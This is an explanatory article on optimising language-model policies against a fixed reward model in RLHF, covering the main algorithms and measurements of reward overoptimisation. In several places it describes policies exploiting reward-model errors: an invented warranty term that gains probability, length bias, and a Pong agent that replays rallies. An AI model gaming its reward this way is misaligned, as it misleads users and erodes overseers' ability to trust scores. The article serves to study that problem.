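# Optimising a Policy Against a Fixed Reward Model, and How to Classify Such Training

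## Policies, reward models and what it means to hold one fixed

Optimising a policy against a fixed reward model means training an AI system, most often a language model, to produce answers that score highly with a second model whose scoring does not change during training. This is the last stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to build ChatGPT and leading developers still use alongside newer techniques.

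Training against a reward model suits tasks where people can recognise a good answer more easily than they can specify one. Nobody has a formula for a tactful reply to a complaint, but most people can compare two replies and pick the better one. A reward model is trained on many such choices to score answers, and the language model is then adjusted until its answers score well. The score is only an estimate of what people value, and training hard for a high score tends to produce answers that score well because of errors in the estimate. Some developers keep the reward model fixed during this training, while others retrain or rewrite it along the way, which changes what a rising score means and what anyone checking the system has to examine.

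### Policies, prompts and answers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A program draws one, appends it to the text and repeats. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, give the example of a model that receives "The color of the sky" and adds "is", then "blue". The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens.

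A language model defines a probability distribution over answers y for every prompt x. This distribution, written π(y | x), is called the policy. The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earned a reward. In RLHF, a whole answer usually counts as one action. Training moves probability from some answers to others, so a policy that gets a certain question right 60% of the time might get it right 90% of the time afterwards.

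In an Atari game, the score on the screen provides the reward. Sun and van der Schaar point out that text generation has no such built-in reward, so developers have to supply one. The evaluator is whatever does the scoring. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number or a verdict, which defines what counts as "better" during training. A reward model is an evaluator that developers fit to comparisons between answers.

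### Learning a score from comparisons

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), uses a real comparison as its running example. Two models were asked who the South African president is. One answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the human rater preferred that answer. For training, the record contains the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected one.

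To turn such records into numbers, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose a reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 1.4 and the Zuma answer 0.4. The gap is 1, and σ(1) = 0.73, so the model predicts that raters will choose the Ramaphosa answer 73% of the time. A gap of 0 would give 50% and a gap of 2 would give 88%. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

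The reward model is normally a language model with its last layer replaced. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard construction, in which the new layer outputs one number for a prompt and answer together instead of probabilities for the next token. Training then minimises −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over the recorded pairs. With the scores above, the loss on the South African pair is 0.31. If the rater had chosen "Jacob Zuma", the loss would have been 1.31 and the correction to the score gap about 2.7 times as strong.

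The formula uses only the differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. Adding 100 to every score leaves every prediction unchanged, and so does adding a different constant for each prompt, since raters only compare answers to the same prompt. A score of 3 therefore means nothing by itself, and the comparisons are no evidence that an answer scoring 3 on one prompt is better than an answer scoring 2 on another. Developers have to choose a zero, and in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues shifted the scores so that answers written by their human labellers averaged 0.

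The formula also implies that raters hardly ever err once the gap is large enough, but real raters sometimes click the wrong button even when the choice is obvious. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) allowed for this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* by assuming a 10% chance that the rater responds at random. Honest disagreement is a bigger source of noise. The labellers who produced Ouyang and colleagues' training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The reward models predicted the choices of labellers whose comparisons they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and the choices of other labellers with 69.6%. These figures are close to the agreement rate between labellers, so much of the shortfall probably comes from the labels. The training signal still conflicts with more than a quarter of individual human judgements.

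### Proxy reward, true reward and distance from the start

The proxy reward is the score that the policy trains on, and the true reward is the quality that score stands in for. Someone has to decide what the true reward is, and their choice can be narrower than the term suggests. For example, Ouyang and colleagues write that their procedure fits models to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and they don't claim to have captured "human values".

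Measuring true reward with people is slow and expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by using a large reward model in place of the humans. They defined its scores as the true reward, used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. A reward model used this way is called a gold reward model. With one, researchers can cheaply measure the gap between proxy and true reward, including during overoptimisation, the stage of a run at which the proxy reward still rises while the true reward falls.

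A reward model has most claim to trust on answers like those that raters compared, and these mostly come from the policy as it stood before optimisation. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of that starting model, the reference policy π_ref, and penalise the trained policy for departing from it. The usual measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) · ln( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ), summed over all answers y

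The KL divergence measures how far the trained policy has moved from the reference policy. For each prompt, we draw answers from the trained policy, divide each answer's probability under the trained policy by its probability under the reference policy, and average the natural logarithms of these ratios. Averaging again over prompts gives one figure for the whole policy, measured in nats because the logarithm is natural.

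Two identical policies are 0 nats apart. If the reference policy splits evenly between two answers, training that shifts the split to 90/10 moves the policy 0.37 nats. Training the policy to always give an answer that the reference policy gave one time in a hundred moves it ln 100, or 4.6 nats. The measure is lopsided because it averages over what the trained policy now produces. Adopting a once-rare answer therefore moves the policy a long way, while completely abandoning one of two equally likely answers moves it only 0.69 nats.

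KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved but not in which direction, so a low value is not evidence of good behaviour. Gao and colleagues note that a policy can move in ways that increase KL without changing either the proxy or the gold reward, and that a very small, well-aimed change could alter behaviour substantially while increasing KL only slightly.

### The usual pipeline

The standard procedure has four steps. The figures come from InstructGPT, which set the pattern.

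1. Supervised fine-tuning. A model fresh from pretraining continues text, so it may respond to a question about the capital of France with a question about the capital of Germany. Developers train it to imitate good answers that people have written, in this case for about 13,000 prompts. The result usually serves as the reference policy.
2. Collecting comparisons. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and labellers rank them. A team of about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time, for 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs.
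3. Training the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues used one with 6 billion parameters. They processed all the pairs from a prompt together, because shuffling them into one pool made the reward model overfit within a single pass through the data.
4. Optimising the policy. The policy answers new prompts (31,000 of them, with no human labels), the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm shifts probability towards those that score well, while the KL penalty holds the policy near its starting point.

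The first three steps use human judgement directly, but the fourth uses it only through the reward model, so the outcome depends heavily on how that model scores answers that nobody has compared.

The method began before language models, with Atari games and simulated robots. Christiano and colleagues trained agents on these tasks by having people compare pairs of video clips one or two seconds long. With 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, they taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, for which no ready-made reward function existed. They used comparisons because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores. Lambert traces the move to language models to 2019. Ouyang and colleagues then applied the method to the broad mix of instructions that customers were sending to OpenAI. Their labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter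 InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters. OpenAI said it trained ChatGPT by the same methods, with slight differences in how it collected the data.

### Tests, proof checkers and rubrics

Developers now often use a learned reward model alongside other evaluators. When a program can check an answer, they can do without learned preferences and give a positive reward for a correct answer and zero otherwise. The program may compare a final number with a known solution, run code against a test suite, or verify every step of a formal proof. Lambert describes, for example, how the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 was trained with a long stretch of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, then a final stage that combined such checks with preference reward models.

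Developers write rubrics for the many requests that are neither as easy to check as arithmetic nor purely a matter of taste. One of Lambert's examples is a prompt from a museum curator who wants five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. Its rubric lists ten criteria, including that the answer names exactly five artefacts and that each comes from a different culture and period. A language model judges whether the answer meets each criterion. *RubricArmor* (2026) combines these judgements in the simplest way, by taking the share of criteria met, so an answer that meets eight out of ten scores 0.8. Other schemes weight the criteria by importance.

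These evaluators produce proxy rewards too. A program can pass its tests and still be wrong, and a judge can misread an answer. Sun and van der Schaar observe that even mathematics has no oracle to declare an outcome correct, so the reward has to come from data. A proof checker comes closest to avoiding this problem, since what it accepts does follow from the axioms, but somebody still has to check that the formal statement is the one they meant to prove.

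### What "fixed" means

A reward model is fixed if the function that maps a prompt and answer to a score does not change during the training run. Any given prompt and answer therefore get the same score before the first training step as after the last.

As training changes the policy, its answers resemble less and less the ones that labellers compared, which for InstructGPT came mostly from the supervised models. An accuracy of 72% on such comparisons describes the reward model near the start of the run. Ten thousand updates later, its accuracy on the policy's answers can be much lower, even though its parameters haven't changed.

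The definition covers one run. Ouyang and colleagues point out that developers can repeat the last three steps of the pipeline by collecting comparisons on the latest policy, using them to train a new reward model, and then training a new policy. A round is the stretch of training between changes of reward model, so the reward model is fixed within each round.

In other systems the evaluator changes while the policy trains. In Christiano and colleagues' original system, people kept comparing clips throughout training, and the reward predictor kept updating. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for such methods, notes that the reward function may therefore be non-stationary. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), a language model compares the policy's answers with those of a control policy at each training step and writes new criteria, which then count towards the reward.

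Whether the reward model is fixed affects what anyone judging safety can conclude from a score. With a fixed reward model and the same prompts, a lasting rise in the average score must come from a change in the policy, and a flaw found in the reward model before the run will still be there at the end. If the reward model has changed, the score may have risen because the answers improved or because the scoring became more lenient, and the policy's own outputs may have influenced the new scoring.

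A fixed reward model is not necessarily safer than one updated during training. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all their comparisons at the start of training, the reward predictors captured only part of the task. On the game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played the same rally over and over. The mismatch between the comparisons and the agents' later behaviour was probably worse than it would be for a developer starting from a competent language model, because the comparisons showed agents that had barely begun to play. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people should keep giving feedback while the policy learns.

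## Optimising a policy against a fixed reward model

Once the reward model is fixed, the last step of the pipeline is an optimisation problem with an exact solution. Nobody can compute that solution directly for a language model, because it would mean scoring every possible answer. The training methods in use approximate it in different ways.

### The objective and its solution

Developers combine the proxy reward and the KL penalty in one quantity to be maximised:

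J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the mean proxy reward of the policy's answers. The coefficient β sets how much reward is subtracted for each nat of divergence from the reference policy. With β = 2, a change that moves the policy from 0 to 0.5 nats must raise the mean proxy reward by more than 1 to increase the objective.

The policy that maximises this objective is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

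where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. In words, multiply each answer's reference probability by exp(reward/β), then renormalise. This formula appears throughout the literature, for example in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), and the proof is short. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r = β ln(π*/π_ref) + β ln Z. Putting that expression in place of r in the objective turns it into

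J(π) = β ln Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on the policy we are training. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so J is highest when π equals π*.

The formula also shows that only the ratio of reward to β matters. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so a published value of β means little unless we know how widely the scores are spread. An answer the reference policy never gives keeps a probability of zero, however high its score. This offers little protection in practice, because a language model assigns some tiny probability to almost any text.

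### An example with three answers

Suppose a customer asks whether the warranty covers a cracked screen, and the reference policy has three possible answers: a vague one with probability 0.70, a correct one with probability 0.29, and one that confidently invents a warranty term with probability 0.01. Their true rewards are 0, 1 and −2. The reward model scores the first two correctly but scores the invented one too highly, so the proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 4.

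With β = 2, the multipliers exp(r/β) are 1, 1.65 and 7.39. Multiplying by the reference probabilities gives 0.70, 0.478 and 0.074, which add up to 1.252. Dividing by that total gives the new probabilities, 0.56, 0.38 and 0.06. The same arithmetic for other values of β gives:

| Policy | Vague | Correct | Invented | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0 |
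| β = 4 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| β = 2 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| β = 1 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 1.46 | −0.15 | 0.75 |

The proxy reward rises with each row of the table. The true reward rises slightly at first, because the correct answer gains more probability than the invented one. It then falls, because the invented answer's multiplier grows much faster as β shrinks. At β = 2, the true reward is already slightly lower than it was for the starting policy, though the policy has moved less than a tenth of a nat.

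These are exact solutions of the stated problem, so a better optimiser would only reach them sooner. The damage comes from a single wrong score on an answer that the reference policy almost never gave.

### Policy gradients

Since nobody can score every possible answer, training works from samples. REINFORCE is the basic policy-gradient method, and one update goes like this:

1. The policy answers a batch of prompts.
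2. The reward model scores each answer, and the program subtracts the KL term for that answer, which leaves R = r − β ln(π/π_ref).
3. For each answer, the program works out which small change to the policy's parameters would make that answer more likely.
4. It weights each of these changes by R, averages them over the batch and takes a small step in the resulting direction.

The reward model can be a black box, since the procedure only needs its scores.

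The method is very noisy in this simple form. If every score were 100 points higher, each update would make whatever the policy happened to sample more likely. Implementations therefore subtract a baseline, such as the mean reward of the batch, and weight each answer by the difference, called the advantage. Subtracting a baseline reduces the noise without changing the expected update, according to *Reinforcement Learning*, the publisher Manning's outline of a chapter in Lambert's book. A variant called RLOO uses the mean reward of the other answers to the same prompt as the baseline.

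The updates stop when every answer has the same R, because no answer is then better than average. At β = 1 in the warranty example, all three answers then have an R of 0.71. The invented answer scores 4, but it has become about 27 times as likely as it was, so it receives a penalty of ln 26.8, or 3.29.

How quickly training reaches that point depends on which answers the policy samples, because an update can reinforce only sampled answers. At the start, the invented answer has by far the largest advantage, 3.67, but the policy samples it only 1% of the time. A batch of 100 answers to this prompt therefore has a 37% chance of missing it.

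REINFORCE is simple and needs no extra learned model. The developer chooses a baseline, a learning rate and a batch size, and has to generate new answers after each step.

### PPO: reusing a batch safely

Generating text can take up much of the time in this kind of training, so developers like to use each batch for several updates. After the first update, however, the answers come from a policy that is slightly out of date. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), corrects for this by weighting each token by the ratio ρ of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that generated it. Maximising the weighted advantage without any limit would lead to excessively large updates, so PPO maximises

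min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where A is the advantage and the clip function cuts ρ off at the two limits. Take ε = 0.2. If a token has an advantage of +1, raising its probability improves the objective until ρ reaches 1.2, and after that there is nothing more to gain. If the advantage is −1, lowering the probability stops paying at 0.8. Taking the minimum deals with updates that went the wrong way. If the probability of a bad token has risen until ρ = 1.5, the clipped term is −1.2 and the unclipped term −1.5. The minimum selects −1.5, which still changes with ρ, so the next update can bring the probability back down.

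PPO also trains a value function, a second network that predicts from each point in an answer how much reward the whole answer will earn. This helps because the reward model gives only one score per answer. Suppose an answer starts well but invents a warranty term halfway through. A good value function predicts a high reward up to that point and a different one after it, so the update can raise or lower the probability of the tokens where the prediction changed.

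OpenAI used PPO to train InstructGPT, and PPO dominated early RLHF. Its advantages are that it reuses batches and assigns credit token by token. Its main drawback is that it needs a lot of memory, because the value network is often as large as the policy and has to be loaded alongside the policy, the reference policy and the reward model.

Clipping may also have less effect than its reputation suggests. Manning notes that developers often take only one gradient step per batch when training language models. The current policy is then still the one that generated the answers, so ρ is 1 and nothing is clipped. In such runs, the KL penalty provides most of the restraint on the policy.

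### GRPO: comparing answers within a group

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) removes the value network. DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), and it became popular for training reasoning models after the company released DeepSeek R1. The policy generates a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. GRPO otherwise resembles PPO, including the clipping, but implementations usually put the KL penalty in the loss instead of subtracting it from the reward.

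Suppose a group of eight answers to the warranty question contains six vague ones and two correct ones. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each vague one −0.58. If the invented answer, which the reward model overrates, replaces one of the vague answers, the mean rises to 0.75 and the standard deviation to 1.30. The invented answer then has an advantage of 2.50, and the advantage of each correct answer drops from 1.73 to 0.19.

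If all the answers in a group score the same, every advantage is zero, so the policy learns nothing from that prompt. This is common with pass/fail rewards, when a problem is so easy or so hard that the whole group passes or fails.

The developer's main choice is the size of the group. Lambert notes that GRPO often uses far more answers per prompt than PPO, since an answer's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the other answers in its group. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found no further gain on maths problems from groups larger than eight. GRPO is appealing because it avoids the memory and trouble of a value network, but it doesn't assign credit to individual tokens, so the sentence containing the invented warranty term gets the same advantage as the greeting.

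### Best-of-n sampling

In best-of-n, the reference policy generates n answers, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. This method involves no training, and the developer chooses only n.

In the warranty example, the system returns the invented answer if it appears among the n samples. If it doesn't, the system returns the correct answer if that appears, and otherwise the vague one. The mean true reward rises from 0.27 for a single sample to 0.64 at n = 4 and peaks at 0.71 at n = 7. It then falls to 0.55 at n = 16 and −0.90 at n = 100, while the proxy reward keeps rising.

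Best-of-16 has a mean proxy reward of 1.44, almost the same as the β = 1 policy in the table. But its mean true reward is 0.55, compared with −0.15 for that policy, even though best-of-16 is further from the reference policy (1.29 nats against 0.75). This is because best-of-n uses only the ranking of the answers, so best-of-16 returns the invented answer 15% of the time whether the reward model scores it 4 or 1.1. The KL-regularised solution depends exponentially on the size of the error, and with a score of 1.1 the β = 1 policy would give the invented answer only 2% of the time. Best-of-n is therefore less affected than the KL-regularised solution by a few wildly inflated scores, but more affected by many narrow misrankings.

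Best-of-n doesn't change the model's parameters, so there is no training run that could become unstable, and developers can switch it off immediately. But every answer requires n generations for as long as the system is in use. Developers can do the extra sampling only once by fine-tuning the model on the highest-scoring answers.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the recorded comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). It relies on the rearranged solution from earlier:

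r(x, y) = β ln( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β ln Z(x)

Any policy can therefore be read as the exact solution for some reward function. In the β = 1 row of the table, the logarithms of the probability ratios are −0.71, 0.29 and 3.29. These are the original scores of 0, 1 and 4, each lowered by 0.71. The missing constant is ln Z, which is the same for every answer to a prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between scores, so the constant cancels, and what remains is a loss that contains no reward model:

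−ln σ( β ln(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − β ln(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)) )

Training on this loss is ordinary supervised learning. The program computes the probability of each answer under the policy and under the reference policy, then adjusts the policy to make the chosen answer more likely relative to the other.

DPO still optimises against a fixed reward. The implied scores change during training because they come from the policy itself, but the preference comparisons stay the same, and so does the reward function that best fits them. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) makes this assumption explicit by holding both the reward model and the reference model fixed in its derivation. With DPO, the developer has no separate reward model to test before the run.

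The developer chooses β and a set of comparisons. DPO takes little compute, is easy to run, and accepts answers from any source, including other models. Its weakness is that the loss is less closely tied to the goal. Lanchantin and colleagues note that no theorem guarantees how much the expected reward rises when the DPO loss falls. The loss depends only on the gap between two answers, so it can fall while the chosen answer becomes less likely, if the rejected one loses probability faster.

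The same equation works with explicit scores. The REBEL algorithm adjusts the policy until differences in β ln(π/π_ref) match differences in reward. Moonshot trained its Kimi models with a related method.

### An accurate reward model can be slow to learn from

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, meaning how often it ranks two answers correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that accuracy is not enough for policy-gradient training. The scores also have to differ noticeably among the answers the policy is likely to give. The paper measures this difference by reward variance, which is the variance of the scores over answers sampled from the policy.

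Suppose a second reward model scores the three warranty answers 0, 0.01 and 0.04. It ranks them in the same order as the first, so its accuracy is the same, but every advantage is a hundred times smaller and so is the first policy-gradient step. Razin and colleagues proved that low reward variance slows training throughout, because a small gradient cannot grow quickly. In their theorem, the minimum time for a given gain scales as the variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance a thousandfold raises that minimum tenfold.

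They tested this by training a 2.8-billion-parameter model, using a strong public reward model as the gold reward model. They trained five reward models on different mixes of data and made a sixth by moving the true scores closer together without changing their order. The sixth was therefore perfectly accurate, but its variance was only 0.11. The reward model trained entirely on the policy's own answers had a variance of 0.63 but ranked only 66% of pairs of those answers correctly.

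The perfectly accurate model raised the true reward more slowly than less accurate ones. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers, and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. There were only six reward models, one of them built to make the point, so the exact values should not be taken too seriously. In the first couple of epochs, some proxies worked better than training on the true reward. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and could start to fall.

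Variance depends on both the policy and the reward model. In a second experiment with several starting policies and four public reward models, the best reward model differed between policies. Training against the reward model with the highest variance raised that model's score the most every time, but the model was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise with it. High variance makes a policy learn faster, but this includes learning from the reward model's mistakes.

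Multiplying all the scores by a constant can make the updates larger, but with β unchanged, it is the same as weakening the KL penalty. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, also makes the updates larger, but it magnifies any noise in the small differences. Small gaps between scores are not a problem for best-of-n, which ignores their size, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it.

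### Coverage collapse and reference resets

Training can also stall when the reward model separates answers well. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies a policy's coverage, meaning how readily it produces the highest-scoring answers. For example, a policy that gives the top-scoring answer one time in six needs six tries on average to find it. The paper proves that REINFORCE can greatly increase the number of tries needed, even while the mean reward rises at every step.

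In a small example of this mechanism, the best answer scores 1 and has probability 0.05, a decent answer scores 0.8 and has probability 0.65, and a bad answer scores 0 and has probability 0.30. Each answer has its own adjustable parameter, and raising it makes the answer more likely. A policy-gradient step changes each parameter in proportion to the answer's probability times its advantage. The mean score is 0.57, so the change is proportional to about 0.05 × 0.43 = 0.02 for the best answer and 0.65 × 0.23 = 0.15 for the decent one. The decent answer's parameter rises so much more that, after renormalisation, the best answer's probability falls. As the best answer becomes rarer, its updates shrink further and the reward plateaus.

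In the worst case that Huang and colleagues constructed, the starting policy gives the best answer at least one time in six. Best-of-n would find it within a few tries, but REINFORCE needs a number of steps that grows exponentially as the target gets closer to the optimum. This happens even with exact gradients, so sampling noise isn't the cause. A KL penalty to the starting policy doesn't prevent it. The penalty has to be weak to let the policy get near the optimum, and a weak penalty doesn't pull back hard until the policy has already gone wrong.

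Their remedy is to reset the reference policy. The developer trains for a while with a strong KL penalty, makes the resulting policy the new reference, and repeats. Each stage makes a small, easy improvement, and these accumulate. For a simplified class of policies, Huang and colleagues proved that versions of PPO and GRPO with resets come close to the optimum in polynomially many steps. They also found that clipping limits how much data the algorithm needs when some probability ratios become large, but does not replace the KL penalty. DeepSeek's published procedures already include resets. The theory treats a whole answer as one action and its lower bound is a worst case, so we can't infer from it how often coverage collapses in real language models.

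Resets have a cost that matters more when the reward model is flawed. If each stage reaches its exact solution, the policy after t stages is

π_t(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp( t · r(x, y) / β )

with π_ref the original reference policy. Four stages at β = 4 therefore end at the same place as a single run at β = 1. In the warranty example that means a mean true reward of −0.15, although the penalty was never relaxed. "Optimal" in this theory means optimal according to the reward model, and for the warranty question that is the invented answer. Anyone checking a run with resets should measure the KL divergence from the original model as well as from the latest reference.

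Experiments have given mixed results on whether to keep the reference policy fixed. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained on maths problems with an online form of DPO, a fixed reference made it more likely that answers would shrink to almost nothing and performance would drop. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, ran REBEL for five rounds and reset the reference after each. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark judged by a language model, rose to 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. A version that corrected for how far the policy had already moved from the original model was still improving in the fifth round, when it reached 44.1%. These differences are small but consistent with the formula.

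### When online optimisation beats offline fitting

PPO and GRPO are online methods because they train on answers that the policy generates during the run. The original DPO is offline and trains on answers collected beforehand. DPO can also run online, where the current policy generates new answers and a fixed reward model is used to identify the better and the worse one. Offline and online DPO can be compared cleanly because they use the same loss and differ only in the source of the answers.

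Lanchantin and colleagues made this comparison with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. With a program checking answers during training, the model's accuracy on the Math500 benchmark rose from 47.4% to 53.7% with offline DPO, 58.7% with online DPO and 58.1% with GRPO. A version of DPO that updated the answer-writing model only once every 100 steps reached 58.9%. The last three results are within the margin of error of each other, so training on answers from a recent version of the model mattered much more than the choice of algorithm, and it did not have to be the latest version. Online training also clearly outperformed offline training on open-ended requests scored by a fixed reward model.

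Kim and colleagues found a similar gap on AlpacaEval. A Llama model that scored 32.0% reached 41.3% after three passes of offline DPO and 45.4% after three rounds of online DPO. They attribute the online advantage to coverage. A better policy writes better answers, so comparing them gives more information about the best policy and makes the next update more accurate. In their theory, the data needed to get within an error ε of the target grows as ln(1/ε) for online DPO, but as 1/ε² for any method limited to answers from the starting policy. For an error of 0.01, those factors are about 5 and 10,000.

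The theory assumes that every new comparison comes from an accurate source. A fixed reward model, however, learned only from the original comparisons, so its scores for new answers contain no new information about what people want. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025), Swamy and colleagues proved that, under idealised conditions, fitting a reward model and then optimising against it gives the same policy as DPO on the same data. They then trained models to summarise online posts, holding the data, the starting model and the loss constant. A later version of the paper reports that a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained with offline DPO beat human-written summaries 49.7% of the time, with GPT-4o as judge. A second pass over the data raised this to 52.2%. Online DPO from the same starting point reached 56.1%, and a round of online DPO after offline DPO reached 59.3%, without any new human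 labels.

Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations for why online training outperformed offline DPO. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely helped, which is evidence against the idea that it did better simply because it had more examples. The KL penalty was the same in both conditions, so it couldn't explain the gap either. The remaining explanation is that recognising a good summary is easier than writing one. A limited set of comparisons is enough to learn a decent reward model, and online training then searches only among policies that are optimal for such a reward model. Offline DPO has to learn to write good summaries directly from the same data, which is harder.

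If this explanation is right, the advantage of online training should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. The researchers tested this in two ways. When the summaries were only two words long, online training gained about one percentage point at most. When the reward was word overlap with a reference summary, which a judge could compute only if it knew the reference, online training gained nothing. These results could have contradicted the prediction but matched it, although the experiments covered only one kind of task and fairly small models.

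Online training also gives a policy more chances to find what the reward model overrates. In Lanchantin and colleagues' chat experiments, answers grew longer during training because the reward model favoured length. The model trained online on chat requests alone did much better on chat benchmarks, but its accuracy on Math500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%.

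## Measuring how true quality changes as the score rises

The proxy reward keeps rising during overoptimisation, so researchers have to measure the true reward many times during a run to find the point where quality starts to fall. The differences between neighbouring measurements are small, and detecting them would take a great many human ratings. Most of what researchers know about this point therefore comes from experiments with gold reward models.

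### The gold-model procedure

Gao and colleagues established the method in 2022, and most later studies follow its outline:

1. Label pairs of answers with the gold model and train proxies on the labels. Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's reward model as the gold model and always marked the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. Their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
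2. Optimise a policy against one proxy, keeping the gold scores out of training. They used best-of-n and PPO, mostly on a policy with 1.2 billion parameters.
3. Score the policy's answers with both reward models at intervals, and plot the two averages against the KL divergence from the starting policy.

For best-of-n, one large batch of N answers provides the whole curve. When the batch is sorted from lowest to highest proxy score, the answer in place i has the highest proxy score in a random subset of n answers with probability C(i−1, n−1)/C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Multiplying each answer's gold score by this probability and adding the results gives the average gold reward for any n up to N.

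Gao and colleagues shifted the proxy and gold rewards so that the starting policy averaged 0 on both. From there the proxy reward kept climbing, while the gold reward rose and then fell.

One of their test questions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and the gold model gave it 0.48. Out of 100, the proxy scored a sentence about a tornado highest, at 0.90, and the gold model gave it −0.34. The gold score on this question recovered at larger n. The smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many questions.

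### The fitted curves

KL divergence behaves like a squared distance when a policy changes only a little, so Gao and colleagues worked with its square root, d = √KL. They found that these two formulas fit the gold reward R well:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The coefficient α describes how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β describes how strongly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. Both come from fitting the curve to data. This β is unrelated to the β that sets the strength of the KL penalty.

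To turn d into a number of samples, we need the KL divergence of best-of-n. Give each answer a rank u, the share of the reference policy's answers that score below it. For a single sample, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n samples has density n·u^(n−1), so its KL divergence is the average of ln(n·u^(n−1)), which equals ln n + (n−1) times the average of ln u. For the best of n, ln u averages −1/n, and therefore

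KL = ln n − (n−1)/n

The coefficients in these examples are made up. For best-of-n with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the slope of R is α − 2βd, which reaches zero at d = α/(2β) = 2.5. R therefore peaks at a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, or n of about 1,400. For reinforcement learning with α = 1 and β = 0.4, the slope is α − β − β ln d, which reaches zero when ln d = α/β − 1 = 1.5. R then peaks at d ≈ 4.5, or about 20 nats.

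| d | KL (nats) | n for best-of-n | Gold reward, best-of-n | Gold reward, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 147 | 1.20 | 1.45 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 1,400 | 1.25 | 1.58 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.7 billion | 0.45 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 64 | about 10²⁸ | −4.80 | 1.35 |

The location of the reinforcement-learning peak depends strongly on β. Lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from 20 nats to 106, so a developer who estimates the coefficients from a few early measurements could badly misjudge where to stop. Such an error is less serious than it sounds because the curve is fairly flat near the top. With β = 0.4, stopping at 10 or 40 nats instead of 20 loses less than 8% of the peak reward.

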